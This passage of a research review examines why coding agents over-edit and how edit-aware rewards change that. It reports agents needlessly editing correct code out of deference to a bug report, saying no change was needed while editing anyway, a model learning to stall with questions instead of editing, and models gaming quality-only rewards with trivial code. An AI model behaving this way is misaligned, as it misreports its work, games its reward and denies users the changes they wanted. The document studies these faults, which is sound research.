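Another of their tests is evidence against a simple habit of editing. In 150 tasks, they applied a weaker model's faulty patch instead of the developers' fix, so the code still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini left this broken code alone in 71% and 77% of tasks, more often than they left correct code alone. These tasks were harder than average, and a recent patch for the reported bug may have misled the agents. But a model that had simply learned to edit on request should have edited this code too.

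In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined tasks that did need a change. They took successful patches by 18 models, undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the agents' code blocks were necessary to pass the tests, compared with 86% of the developers'. When they also counted blocks that changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch, the developers' share was 4.5 points higher than the agents'. So agents write fairly concise code for tasks like those in public training sets, but often make needless changes when the same kind of task requires none, as one would expect if the training tasks were the cause.

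Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the training tasks, while ETH SRI's post calls it a reward design problem, because models have been rewarded for producing patches and not for concluding that none is needed. Neither the paper nor the post tests these explanations, since the researchers ran finished models and did not train any. Their results can show that the behaviour exists but not what caused it.

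Some of their own evidence suggests a different cause. According to the post, the models that left already-fixed code alone were those that tended to push back on nonsensical requests in a separate test, not the best coders. The paper calls changing such code "task-level sycophancy", meaning that the agent accepts the bug report's premise without questioning it. Preference training could produce this deference, and so could training on tasks whose premise is always true.

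### No-change rates after training on buggy programs

Zhan and colleagues provide a better test, because they trained models in several ways on tasks that all contained a bug. The table shows the models' no-change rates on correct programs:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Supervised | DPO | Tests alone | Edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 34.9% | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
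| 9 billion | 36.6% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | – | – | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Always-buggy tasks do not seem to be enough on their own to teach a model to edit correct code. Only training with the test reward alone lowered the no-change rate. The edit-aware reward raised it considerably, even though the model never trained on a correct program. The tasks may still contribute, since a test reward gives no credit for restraint and these tasks never require it.

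Most of the unnecessary editing predates this training. The models were already changing about two-thirds of the correct programs, partly because they were told in the prompt that the code contained bugs.

Although the models made edits more often after training on tests alone, they broke a smaller share of correct programs. The share fell from 19.3% to 17.8% for the smallest model, from 18.7% to 11.4% for the middle one and from 15.5% to 12.6% for the largest. But in real projects where the researchers had already applied the fix, the largest model broke 13.1% after training on tests, up from 11.0%. It broke 8.9% after training with the edit-aware reward.

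A model can leave a program unchanged without having concluded that the program is correct. After training on tests alone, the 9-billion-parameter model left the program unchanged in 34% of cases where its reasoning reached the token limit and 1% of cases where it finished earlier. Before training, these figures were 55% and 18%. The models usually finished early because they had settled on what they took to be a bug, so a different token limit would probably change the no-change rates.

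### Adding correct programs to the training tasks

Zhan and colleagues also added 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones and kept the same prompt. For the buggy programs, the reward still depended on tests alone. For the correct ones, it combined the test result with a penalty on the number of changed lines, so returning the program unchanged earned the highest reward.

| Model size (parameters) | Training programs | Pass rate | Edit precision | Average edited lines | No-change rate | Correct programs broken |
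|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Buggy only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4 billion | Buggy and correct | 50.6% | 53.9% | 3.8 | 73.7% | 7.9% |
| 9 billion | Buggy only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9 billion | Buggy and correct | 61.3% | 55.1% | 5.9 | 71.8% | 7.9% |

The higher no-change rates are unsurprising, because the reward directly favoured them. Edits to buggy programs also shrank, by 10 lines for the smaller model and 6 for the larger, although no penalty applied to those programs in training. The models had learned to change less when given correct code, and this carried over to buggy code.

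The pass rate fell by 4.5 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger. When Zhan and colleagues repeated their edit-aware training three times, pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger, so the smaller model's drop is probably real, while the larger model's could be noise.

The researchers added the correct programs and the penalty at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task whose program is already correct, changing 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 lines, and all six pass the tests. A test reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The penalty gives each unchanged program an advantage of +0.71 and the 20-line edit an advantage of −2.14.

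Training on correct programs with tests as the only reward could still teach a model to edit less, because edits sometimes break the programs. If one of the six attempts broke the program, that attempt would get an advantage of −2.24 and each of the others +0.45, whether or not they had changed anything. Editing would become less common on balance, since an unchanged program always passes. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model broke 19% of the correct programs, so the effect would not be negligible. The researchers did not run this version, which would isolate the effect of the tasks.

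They trained one version of the 4-billion-parameter model with Ke and colleagues' penalty on edit size but no correct programs. It averaged 3.7 edited lines, almost the same as the 3.8 it averaged with correct programs added, and its pass rate was 53.3%. A penalty is therefore enough to make edits small even when every training program is broken. It remains unclear whether correct programs alone would be enough.

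Reinforcement learning on mathematics offers a parallel. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that training only on answerable problems could cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable ones by more than 80%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. On one set of unanswerable problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture declined 85% of the time, compared with 8% for the same model trained only on answerable problems. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points, depending on the test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved at declining unanswerable problems.

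Here too, the added problems came with a reward for the desired behaviour, since the model scored 1 for writing "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. But an unanswerable problem has no correct answer, so any sensible reward for correctness would give a made-up answer no credit. By contrast, a correct program passes its tests whether the model makes a harmless edit or leaves it unchanged. Changing the mix of tasks is therefore likely to achieve less in code than in mathematics, unless the reward also depends on the edit.

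### Repeated requests to refactor

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users keep asking for changes. They used 50 short Java files containing standard algorithms and 10 larger student programs, all already fairly clean. A language model playing a developer asked each agent ten times to refactor each program, that is, to restructure the code without changing what it does. The simulated developer could not say what to change or why. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

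On the algorithm files, agents added, deleted or altered an average of 8 to 31 times the original number of lines before they first left the code unchanged. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, but it never stopped within the ten turns, so its figure covers the whole session and works out to about three times the file's length per turn. Some of these files had only 13 lines, which makes large multiples easy to reach. On the student programs, which had at least 1,395 lines, the averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 times the original length.

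Some of the editing was useful. Standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved sharply after the first turn but barely improved after that, while the code kept growing. Every model added more classes and methods than it removed. Opus 4.8, for example, added 42 per algorithm file and removed 7.

Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance and treat it as a form of sycophancy. Earlier research attributes sycophancy to preference training, because human raters reward agreeable answers. If Jiang and colleagues are right, preference rewards can cause code bloat even when raters don't prefer long code, by making models less likely to refuse.

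The study cannot establish this because it compared finished commercial models, not training methods. Every turn also explicitly asked for refactoring, so an agent that edited was following its instructions. Supervised training on examples of instructions and answers would also encourage that, as would reinforcement learning on tasks that always need a change. In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the requests, and agents changed even more code when the simulated developer gave concrete, expert-like directions. But such directions also give an agent more reason to edit, so the result does not show whether it was trying to please the user.

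The best evidence for deference is that agents resumed editing after they had stopped. On the algorithm files, Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, at turn 3.2 on average, but its later changes totalled 6.7 times the original length, more than any other model's. However, stopping early left it nearly seven more turns to edit, while the GPT models had few or none. Further requests weakened its restraint but did not remove it, since it changed about 2.9 times the original length per turn up to and including the first stop, and about 1.0 times per turn afterwards.

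Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn in which they said no change was needed. On the student programs, Opus 4.8 did this in 72% of the turns with such a statement. The researchers found these statements with a keyword search, which they checked by seeing whether the agent had left the code alone. By that standard, 28% of the turns flagged across the study were errors. But the researchers also count these turns as contradictions between words and actions, so an unknown share of the contradictions may be false matches from the search.

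Feedback from users can also make a model edit too little. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on how users respond to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until they changed the reward. Most of these users presumably wanted their code changed, so a flawed reward can teach a model not to edit even when its training tasks call for a change.

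## Rewards that count the edit as well as the tests

Cursor found with Composer that a model learns to leave code alone if a bad edit earns a lower reward than no edit. An edit-aware reward therefore has to penalize surplus code while still scoring a working repair clearly higher than no repair. Researchers published at least four such rewards in 2026, which balance these two aims differently.

### Four formulas

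Zhu and colleagues give a passing patch a fixed score and subtract its excess edit distance:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance if the patch passes, and −0.2 if it fails

A patch as small as the known fix scores 0.1. Once a working patch's excess rises above 0.3, it scores lower than a broken patch.

Ke and colleagues call their version EA-GRPO, for edit-aware GRPO. It penalizes large patches only on tasks that the model already solves reliably:

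reward = 1 − β × σ((D − mean of D) / standard deviation of D) if the patch passes, and 0 if it fails

D is the edit cost, the number of changed lines divided by the length of the broken program. The mean and standard deviation cover only the passing patches in the group, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the best setting tested, β is 0.05, so a passing patch always scores at least 0.95, and the penalty applies only if at least 80% of the group passes.

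Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, multiply a score for similarity to the original code by a score for running correctly:

reward = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer) × (0.2 × build + 0.4 × old tests + 0.4 × new tests)

Here D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), calculated separately for the model's edit and the developer's. "Build" is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. "Old tests" is the share of the original code's passing tests that still pass after the model's edit, and "new tests" is the share of its failing tests that now pass. An edit with the same D as the developer's scores 0.75 on similarity, and one with ten times that D scores 0.23. Because D multiplies characters by lines, changing only about three times as many of each is enough to lower the score to 0.23.

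PreciseCoder, the reward by Zhan and colleagues, depends on how much of the edit was necessary:

reward = 2/3 × test result + 1/3 × F1

F1 combines edit precision and recall, as in the DPO ranking. For a passing patch, recall counts as 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the precision. A long edit can still score well if the bug needed a long fix.

PreciseCoder standardizes the test result and F1 separately within each group before adding them. Zhan and colleagues prove that a passing patch then always gets a larger advantage than a failing one. In a group of six, a passing patch scores at least 2 higher than a failing one on the standardized test result, while any two patches differ by at most √12, or about 3.46, on standardized F1. With the weights above, the passing patch is ahead by at least 1.33 on tests and behind by at most 1.15 on F1.

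### A small patch and a sprawling one

Suppose a function has 20 lines and 100 tokens, and replacing a single-character token fixes its bug. A small patch makes only that change. A sprawling patch makes the same fix but adds nine unnecessary lines containing 60 tokens and 240 characters in total. A third attempt returns the program unchanged, so it still builds and passes its old tests but fails the new ones.

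EA-GRPO also needs a group of outputs, so suppose the model wrote three small patches and two sprawling ones, and once returned the program unchanged. For CROCODIL, suppose the developer's edit was the same as the small patch.

| Reward | Small patch | Sprawling patch | Program unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.10 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| EA-GRPO | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0 |
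| CROCODIL | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.55 |
| PreciseCoder | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |

EA-GRPO's penalty has almost no effect in this group. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, each small patch has an advantage of +0.47 and each sprawling one +0.41, so training reinforces both. But if all six attempts had passed, three small and three sprawling, the advantages would be +1 and −1. The rewards would differ by only about 0.02, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which would also be tiny. The penalty therefore has most of its effect on tasks the model has already mastered, where the size of β makes no difference.

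The first formula could discourage a useful repair. Suppose only one of 16 attempts passes, and it is the sprawling patch. Its reward of −0.27 is below the group's average, so training makes the only working repair less likely. This may matter little in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where every program has a small fix, but it would matter more for bugs that need a rewrite.

Under CROCODIL, leaving a program unchanged can be safer than editing it. An unchanged program that still builds and passes its old tests usually scores about 0.6 (the table shows 0.55 because the developer's edit was so small). A fully correct edit scores less than 0.6 once its D is about twice the developer's, which takes only about 40% more characters and 40% more lines.

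### Smaller edits and the effect on pass rates

Ke and colleagues trained the same models on the same programs with tests alone and with EA-GRPO:

| Language | Model size (parameters) | Pass rate, tests alone | Pass rate, EA-GRPO | Minimal fixes, tests alone | Minimal fixes, EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3 billion | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| Python | 7 billion | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
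| Verilog | 3 billion | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| Verilog | 7 billion | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

The rate of minimal fixes rose in every case, and the pass rate fell in only one, by 1.5 points. After training, almost all of the larger model's working Verilog repairs were minimal. It also wrote Verilog repairs about 15% faster than before, because it copied more of the original program.

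However, the 3-billion-parameter model's attempts became less varied. With ten attempts per Python program, it solved 81% of the programs, hardly more than with one attempt. After training on tests alone, it solved 88% with ten attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model did not have this problem.

A heavier penalty lowers the pass rate. When Ke and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model in Python, the pass rate fell from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the rate of minimal fixes fell too. With β at 0.2 and a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, the pass rate was 85.1%. But when they applied the light penalty to every group, with no threshold, the pass rate was 90.7% and the rate of minimal fixes barely changed. The threshold seems to matter mainly when the penalty is heavy.

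Zhan and colleagues compared EA-GRPO with PreciseCoder on their own one-line bugs. Each cell gives the results for tests alone, EA-GRPO and PreciseCoder, in that order:

| Model size (parameters) | Pass rate | Edit precision | Average edited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.1%, 53.3%, 55.3% | 30.0%, 58.6%, 64.9% | 13.8, 3.7, 3.0 |
| 9 billion | 63.9%, 59.3%, 62.5% | 41.7%, 67.0%, 67.7% | 11.9, 3.5, 3.0 |
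| 27 billion | 76.3%, 77.3%, 79.3% | 43.2%, 77.0%, 79.2% | 7.9, 2.7, 2.6 |

They conclude that penalizing edit size reduces passes, because size has little to do with correctness. The evidence is mixed. EA-GRPO lost 1.8 and 4.6 points on the smaller models but gained a point on the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and they took EA-GRPO's settings from Ke and colleagues' tests on a different model. The 4.6-point loss is probably real, but a light size penalty does not always reduce passes.

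Zhan and colleagues argue for F1 partly because it correlates with passing at more than 0.62, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 for small edit size. But when a program has one bug, a patch that fails to fix it generally has an F1 of zero, so much of this correlation follows from the definition of F1. A better argument is that F1 provides a signal more often. When Zhan and colleagues applied each reward to the same attempts, 39% of groups had no signal under PreciseCoder, compared with 48% under EA-GRPO and 65% under tests alone.

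When PreciseCoder added only recall to the test result, the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit fell from 13.8 lines to 3.8, even though recall doesn't directly penalize surplus lines. The model passed 57.2% of the tasks. To measure recall, the scoring program takes the part of the model's edit at the bug's location and checks whether it works without the rest. A rewrite whose parts depend on each other can fail this check, which probably explains why edits shrank. With precision alone, the average edit shrank further, to 2.6 lines, but the model passed only 52.3% of the tasks.

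Any weight on F1 from 1/6 to 5/6 gave nearly the same pass rate and precision, as one would expect if most of the effect comes from groups in which every attempt passes. Checking which lines were necessary makes training 5% to 7% slower. As a side effect, the 4-billion-parameter model returned an empty answer 6.7% of the time on correct programs, after its reasoning had used up the token budget.

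Zhu and colleagues also tried variants of their reward. The standard form had led to an excess edit distance of 0.050 and a pass rate of 78.2%. Rewarding edit size alone gave an excess of 0.070 and a pass rate of 77.5%. They attribute this result to the data, since the correct answer to each task is by design a very small edit. Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity raised the excess to 0.151 and the added complexity to 0.769, four times as high as without the penalty. They suggest that cognitive complexity is too coarse a measure for small repairs.

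### Real bugs and larger projects

Zhu and colleagues trained on artificial Python bugs, then tested the models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. They used only bugs confined to a single method:

| Model size (parameters) | Pass rate before and after training | Excess edit distance | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 7.4% → 7.0% | 0.114 → 0.060 | 51.9 → 35.3 |
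| 14 billion | 14.9% → 14.5% | 0.105 → 0.074 | 40.3 → 34.5 |

The habit of making small edits thus carried over to another language and to bugs written by people. But the models fixed so few of the bugs that these averages mostly cover the easy ones.

PreciseCoder also worked on bugs unlike those in its training. On Zhan and colleagues' harder set, with longer bugs and larger projects, it raised edit precision by 17 to 20 points and pass rates by 10 to 13 points over the untrained models. The average edit shrank from 37.8 lines to 10.8 for the smallest model and from 18.4 to 6.8 for the largest.

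On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' patches for the issues they resolved were still larger than the developers':

| Model size (parameters) | Reward | Issues resolved | Lines changed beyond the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | Tests alone | 28.1% | 58% |
| 9 billion | EA-GRPO | 27.1% | 37% |
| 9 billion | PreciseCoder | 32.7% | 29% |
| 27 billion | Tests alone | 69.5% | 47% |
| 27 billion | PreciseCoder | 70.8% | 42% |

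For the 9-billion-parameter model, PreciseCoder halved the excess and resolved about 23 more of the 500 issues than training on tests alone. The differences for the larger model are small enough to be due to chance. This might mean bigger models gain less on real issues from such training, but the training used only one-line bugs in short programs. Zhan and colleagues found that it helps to train a model in the setting where it will be used. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter model as an agent that edits a file over several turns, its edit precision in that setting was 67%, compared with 53% for the version trained to answer in one turn.

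Giving the trained 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning to stronger models also raised their edit precision, by 12.4 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 4.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and barely changed their pass rates. Only part of this benefit comes from the edit-aware reward, since reasoning from the model trained on tests alone raised a 27-billion-parameter model's precision by 7.4 points, compared with about 10 points for PreciseCoder's. Much of the benefit may come from the reasoning identifying the bug.

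### The need for a reference patch

Of the four formulas, only EA-GRPO works without a reference patch. Zhu and colleagues' formula depends least on the reference, which only sets the baseline for measuring excess edits. For a one-token fix in a 100-token program, leaving the reference out would change each passing patch's reward by 0.01. CROCODIL needs the size of the developer's edit but not its content.

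PreciseCoder also needs the content of the reference fix, because its scoring program combines parts of the model's edit with parts of the reference. Zhan and colleagues suggest using a model's own passing fix as the reference when no human fix exists. If that fix were bloated, the reward would permit longer edits, because the allowance for each bug grows with the length of the reference.

### Edits that became too small

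CROCODIL's results show the downside of restraint most clearly, because every task in its evaluation needs a change. Zhong and colleagues took Rust pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and had five models each rewrite the original functions in its own style. They then asked each model to apply the requested change to every version. The four open-weight models usually edited their own code less than other models' code, which suggests that some over-editing comes from imposing a preferred style.

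They then trained Olmo3 7B, the heaviest editor of the five, on 355 such tasks. They scaled edit sizes so that 0 was the smallest edit any model made on a task and 1 was the largest. After training, the model's average edit size on functions that Qwen3.5 had written fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. On Claude Haiku 4.5's functions, the average edit size fell from 0.45 to 0.15 and the pass rate rose from 12.4% to 20.9%. On Olmo3's own functions, the pass rate fell from 24.1% to 20.3%.

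Part of the reduction came from the 19.9% of cases in which the trained model returned the function unchanged, all of which were failures. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, the average fell less, from 0.31 to 0.22 on Qwen3.5's functions and from 0.34 to 0.25 on Haiku's.

The unchanged answers are consistent with the formula, which can give a score of about 0.6 for doing nothing. This can explain only some of the tasks, because an unchanged function that does not build scores close to zero, and the rest of the pull request often changed the surrounding code so that the old function no longer compiled. In the evaluation, the unchanged functions built only 19% to 37% of the time, depending on the model.

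The trained model also missed small changes that were necessary. In one task, the rest of the project had replaced the error type LexError with Reject, so the function needed the same change. The original model made it, but the trained model kept LexError and changed something unrelated. Renaming a type throughout a function touches many lines, although each change is trivial, so a penalty on size discourages the rename even when it is the whole task. Normalizing the penalty by the size of the developer's edit should reduce this problem but evidently did not remove it.

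The experiment compares the trained model only with the original model and with a stricter prompt. It doesn't include a run that used the execution score alone, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the similarity term.

### Similarity to the developer's patch without tests

A reward can also compare the model's answer with the developer's patch instead of running tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the developer's patch. This allowed training on projects whose tests would be hard to run.

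The measure comes from Python's standard library and is twice the amount of matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches. If the developer's patch has 100 characters, and the model copies it and adds 400 more, the score is 2 × 100/(100 + 500), or 0.33. Extra code therefore lowers the reward considerably. But a patch that differs from the developer's by one wrong character scores almost 1, although it may not work. A correct fix that takes a different approach can score poorly, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage the model from exploring alternatives.

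The model still learned to repair code. Given the right files and one attempt, it resolved 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% after supervised training. A version rewarded only for exactly matching the developer's patch resolved 29.0%. With 500 attempts per issue, and tests to choose among them, the main version resolved 41.0%. These figures don't measure patch size, so it is unknown whether the reward also reduced over-editing.

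An earlier version of the training data provides a little evidence that the choice of tasks affects how much a model edits. It included only the files that the developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was shown. To counter this, Wei and colleagues added relevant files that needed no change.

### Quality rubrics for open-ended work

A new feature has no known minimal implementation, and the developer's version is only one of many reasonable ones. EA-GRPO could still run, since it needs no reference solution, but it would favour the smallest change that passes the tests. That change might omit checks or structure that the project needs but the tests do not cover.

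Some researchers have therefore turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a rubric-based reward model for software agents, partly because an agent can work inefficiently over a long task without affecting the final test result.

The largest application comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used it on two coding models with 310 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. The tests first separate passing attempts from failing ones. An AI grader then examines all the attempts at a task together, along with the project's files, and can run further checks. It ranks the passing attempts on their general approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the existing code. Each passing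 attempt gets a factor f of at most 1, and its advantage becomes

advantage = (1 − share of attempts that pass) × f / (average f of the passing attempts)

Failing attempts keep their usual advantage. Suppose four of six attempts pass and their factors are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Each passing attempt would ordinarily have an advantage of 0.33, but with the grader the four advantages become 0.44, 0.44, 0.27 and 0.18, with the same total. Even the worst passing attempt keeps a positive advantage, so the method shifts credit towards cleaner code without treating a working solution as a failure.

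In the later stages of training, the smaller model had higher pass rates on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, than it did when trained on tests alone. It also needed fewer turns and tokens. After larger runs that mixed coding with other tasks, the two models scored 67.9% and 71.9% on DeepSWE. Turn and token counts cover the agent's reasoning and commands as well as its code, so a drop in them does not show that the code became shorter.

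Dong and colleagues also tried reducing the credit for weaker passing attempts without giving it to the better ones. The agent's work on each task then grew rapidly longer, and its test results became unstable. They point out that this change leaves the penalties for failure larger than the total credit for success. If that imbalance caused the growth, a judge with no preference for length can still lengthen an agent's work.

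### Whether an AI judge brings length bias back

Letting the judge rank only code that passes the tests limits the harm it can do, because padding cannot earn a failing program a higher reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this approach, using preference rewards only for secondary goals and making them conditional on correct execution where possible.

A judge's bias towards length can still affect the rewards of programs that pass. If a judge scored longer programs 0.02 higher, and every attempt in a group passed, GRPO would magnify that difference just as it magnifies EA-GRPO's small penalty. The model would then learn to write longer code on tasks it could already solve. Dong and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it drops groups in which every attempt passes and does not divide by the standard deviation. The grader's minimality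 criterion should also favour shorter code, although its other criteria might reward extra precautions.

Experiments are needed to show whether these safeguards are enough. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that length bias distorts AI judges' verdicts, which matters when they score readability. Of the 628 studies in its review, only 70 measured any quality besides the one they targeted, so side effects such as longer code could go unnoticed. A direct test would be to train one model with the judge and one without, then count the lines of code in their passing solutions to the same open-ended tasks. People would also have to judge whether any extra lines were useful, since longer code is not always worse.

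Removing the tests from the reward is even riskier. The review describes models that learned to write trivial code when their only reward was a single automated quality score. An empty function is short and easy to read, so a rubric that scores those qualities needs separate evidence that the program works.

An AI judge can also filter the training tasks instead of scoring the answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses one to remove tasks whose instructions are unclear or do not match their tests. Such a judge never sees the model's code, so it cannot reward length directly. Removing any tasks whose hidden tests check for things the instructions never mention should also weaken one incentive for the model to add precautions just in case.

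## What current models do and what developers report

The training experiments used fairly small models and usually a single known reward. Measurements of commercial models show how much surplus code users receive, but seldom which reward produced it.

### Repairs to short functions

Zhu and colleagues tested a range of commercial and open models on their 400 artificial bugs. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the programs with an average excess edit distance of 0.299, and Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91% with 0.075. In a 100-token function, that is equivalent to adding about 45 tokens for GPT-5.5 and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap is consistent with the wide spread between models on the off-by-one bug.

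Across the 50 configurations tested (each a model with a particular reasoning setting), those that made smaller edits tended to have higher pass rates. Every configuration that repaired at least 85% of the programs had an excess below 0.15, and all but one of those that repaired fewer than 80% had an excess above 0.18. This counts against the idea that a high pass rate requires extra code. It doesn't show that extra code causes failures, because a company that trains its model well in one respect may also train it well in others.

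Newer models make smaller edits at some companies but not at others. Without reasoning, the excess fell from 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.15 for Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6. At DeepSeek it rose from 0.20 for V3 to 0.24 for V3.1 and 0.28 for V3.2. At OpenAI it rose from 0.31 for GPT-4.1 to 0.40 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, then fell to 0.30 for GPT-5.5. All three companies probably came to rely more on test rewards over this period. If so, greater use of those rewards does not always make edits larger.

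The excess does not reliably fall as models get larger either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, it rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder scored 0.220, compared with 0.159 for the 30-billion-parameter version, and repaired fewer programs. Reasoning also has no consistent effect, as described earlier.

Zhan and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on programs with one-line bugs, and on correct programs that their prompt described as buggy:

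| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Average edited lines | No-change rate | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 4.1 | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.0% | 53.5% | 5.2 | 31.0% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.1% | 57.8% | 4.8 | 39.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75.3% | 55.3% | 5.2 | 22.1% | 17.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best pass rate, but its edit precision was well below the 79% that a 27-billion-parameter model reached after training with an edit-aware reward. It also changed 52% of the programs that were already correct. Since an unchanged program still works, about 18% of these needless changes must have broken the program.

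OpenAI's models may have improved. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* with an edit precision of only 40%. However, the prompts or the choice of tasks may have differed.

### What the surplus consists of

Of the 530 oversized repairs described earlier, 64% added defensive checks and 63% solved the task again, but these shares differed among the five models that wrote them. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the repairs, and without them the share that added checks falls to 53% and the share that solved the task again rises to 70%. These figures imply that about 81% of GPT-5.5's oversized repairs added checks and a little over half solved the task again.

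The type of extra code also depends on the size of the excess. Among repairs with an excess of up to 0.1, 14% added checks and 2% solved the task again. Among those with an excess of 0.5 or more, about two-thirds added checks and about two-thirds solved the task again. New solutions thus occur mostly in the most oversized repairs.

Only some of the additions are harmless. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to correct a condition so that a function would accept numbers written as text. It also added JSON parsing, handling for lists and single values, checks for infinite numbers and new plot labels. In another, a function was supposed to write each processor measurement on its own line in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but collected the measurements into a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line would now fail.

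Zhu and colleagues checked the categories by having five models independently label 500 repairs. Their labels agreed well on added checks and extra features, but only moderately on whether a repair had changed the function's outputs or side effects.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined patches that resolved their task but were longer than the human solution. Two AI judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged wordy code, such as variables used only once, in around 60% of these patches. They flagged unrequested work in 50–65%, overly defensive code in 20–30% and excessive documentation in a similar share.

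Defensive code seems much rarer here than in Zhu and colleagues' data, partly because the two groups chose patches differently. Zhu and colleagues' 64% covers only repairs with a very large excess, whereas the AI judges were given any patch longer than the human one. Among Zhu and colleagues' repairs with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, 34% added checks, which is not far from the judges' figures.

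The wordy code looks more like a habit of style than something models learned in order to pass hidden tests, because a needless variable cannot help a patch pass. The habit could come from pretraining, example solutions or preference rewards.

### Patches in real projects

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* also reports that the patches models write have been getting larger. Goel and colleagues found that most of the changed blocks in agents' successful patches were necessary, so larger patches don't necessarily contain more unneeded changes. But they tested necessity by undoing whole blocks, so a block that does something necessary would count as needed even if it were twice as long as it should be.

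*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents in public projects. The median pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, far more than the other agents' did, and its code was nested four levels deep, compared with three for the others. This is surprising, given that Claude models made some of the smallest repairs in Zhu and colleagues' test. The tasks were not assigned at random, and the most likely explanation is that people give Claude Code bigger ones.

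The agents also differed in how much they commented their code. At least half of the pull requests from Codex, Devin and human developers added no comment lines. In the median Claude Code pull request, comments made up 7.6% of the added code. The choice of agent explained about 10% of the variation in comments but only about 1% of the variation in nesting.

### Programs that an agent keeps extending

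A single patch cannot show how surplus code builds up. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for more languages, structure-based search, and automatic fixes.

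The researchers measured verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate the structure of other lines. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

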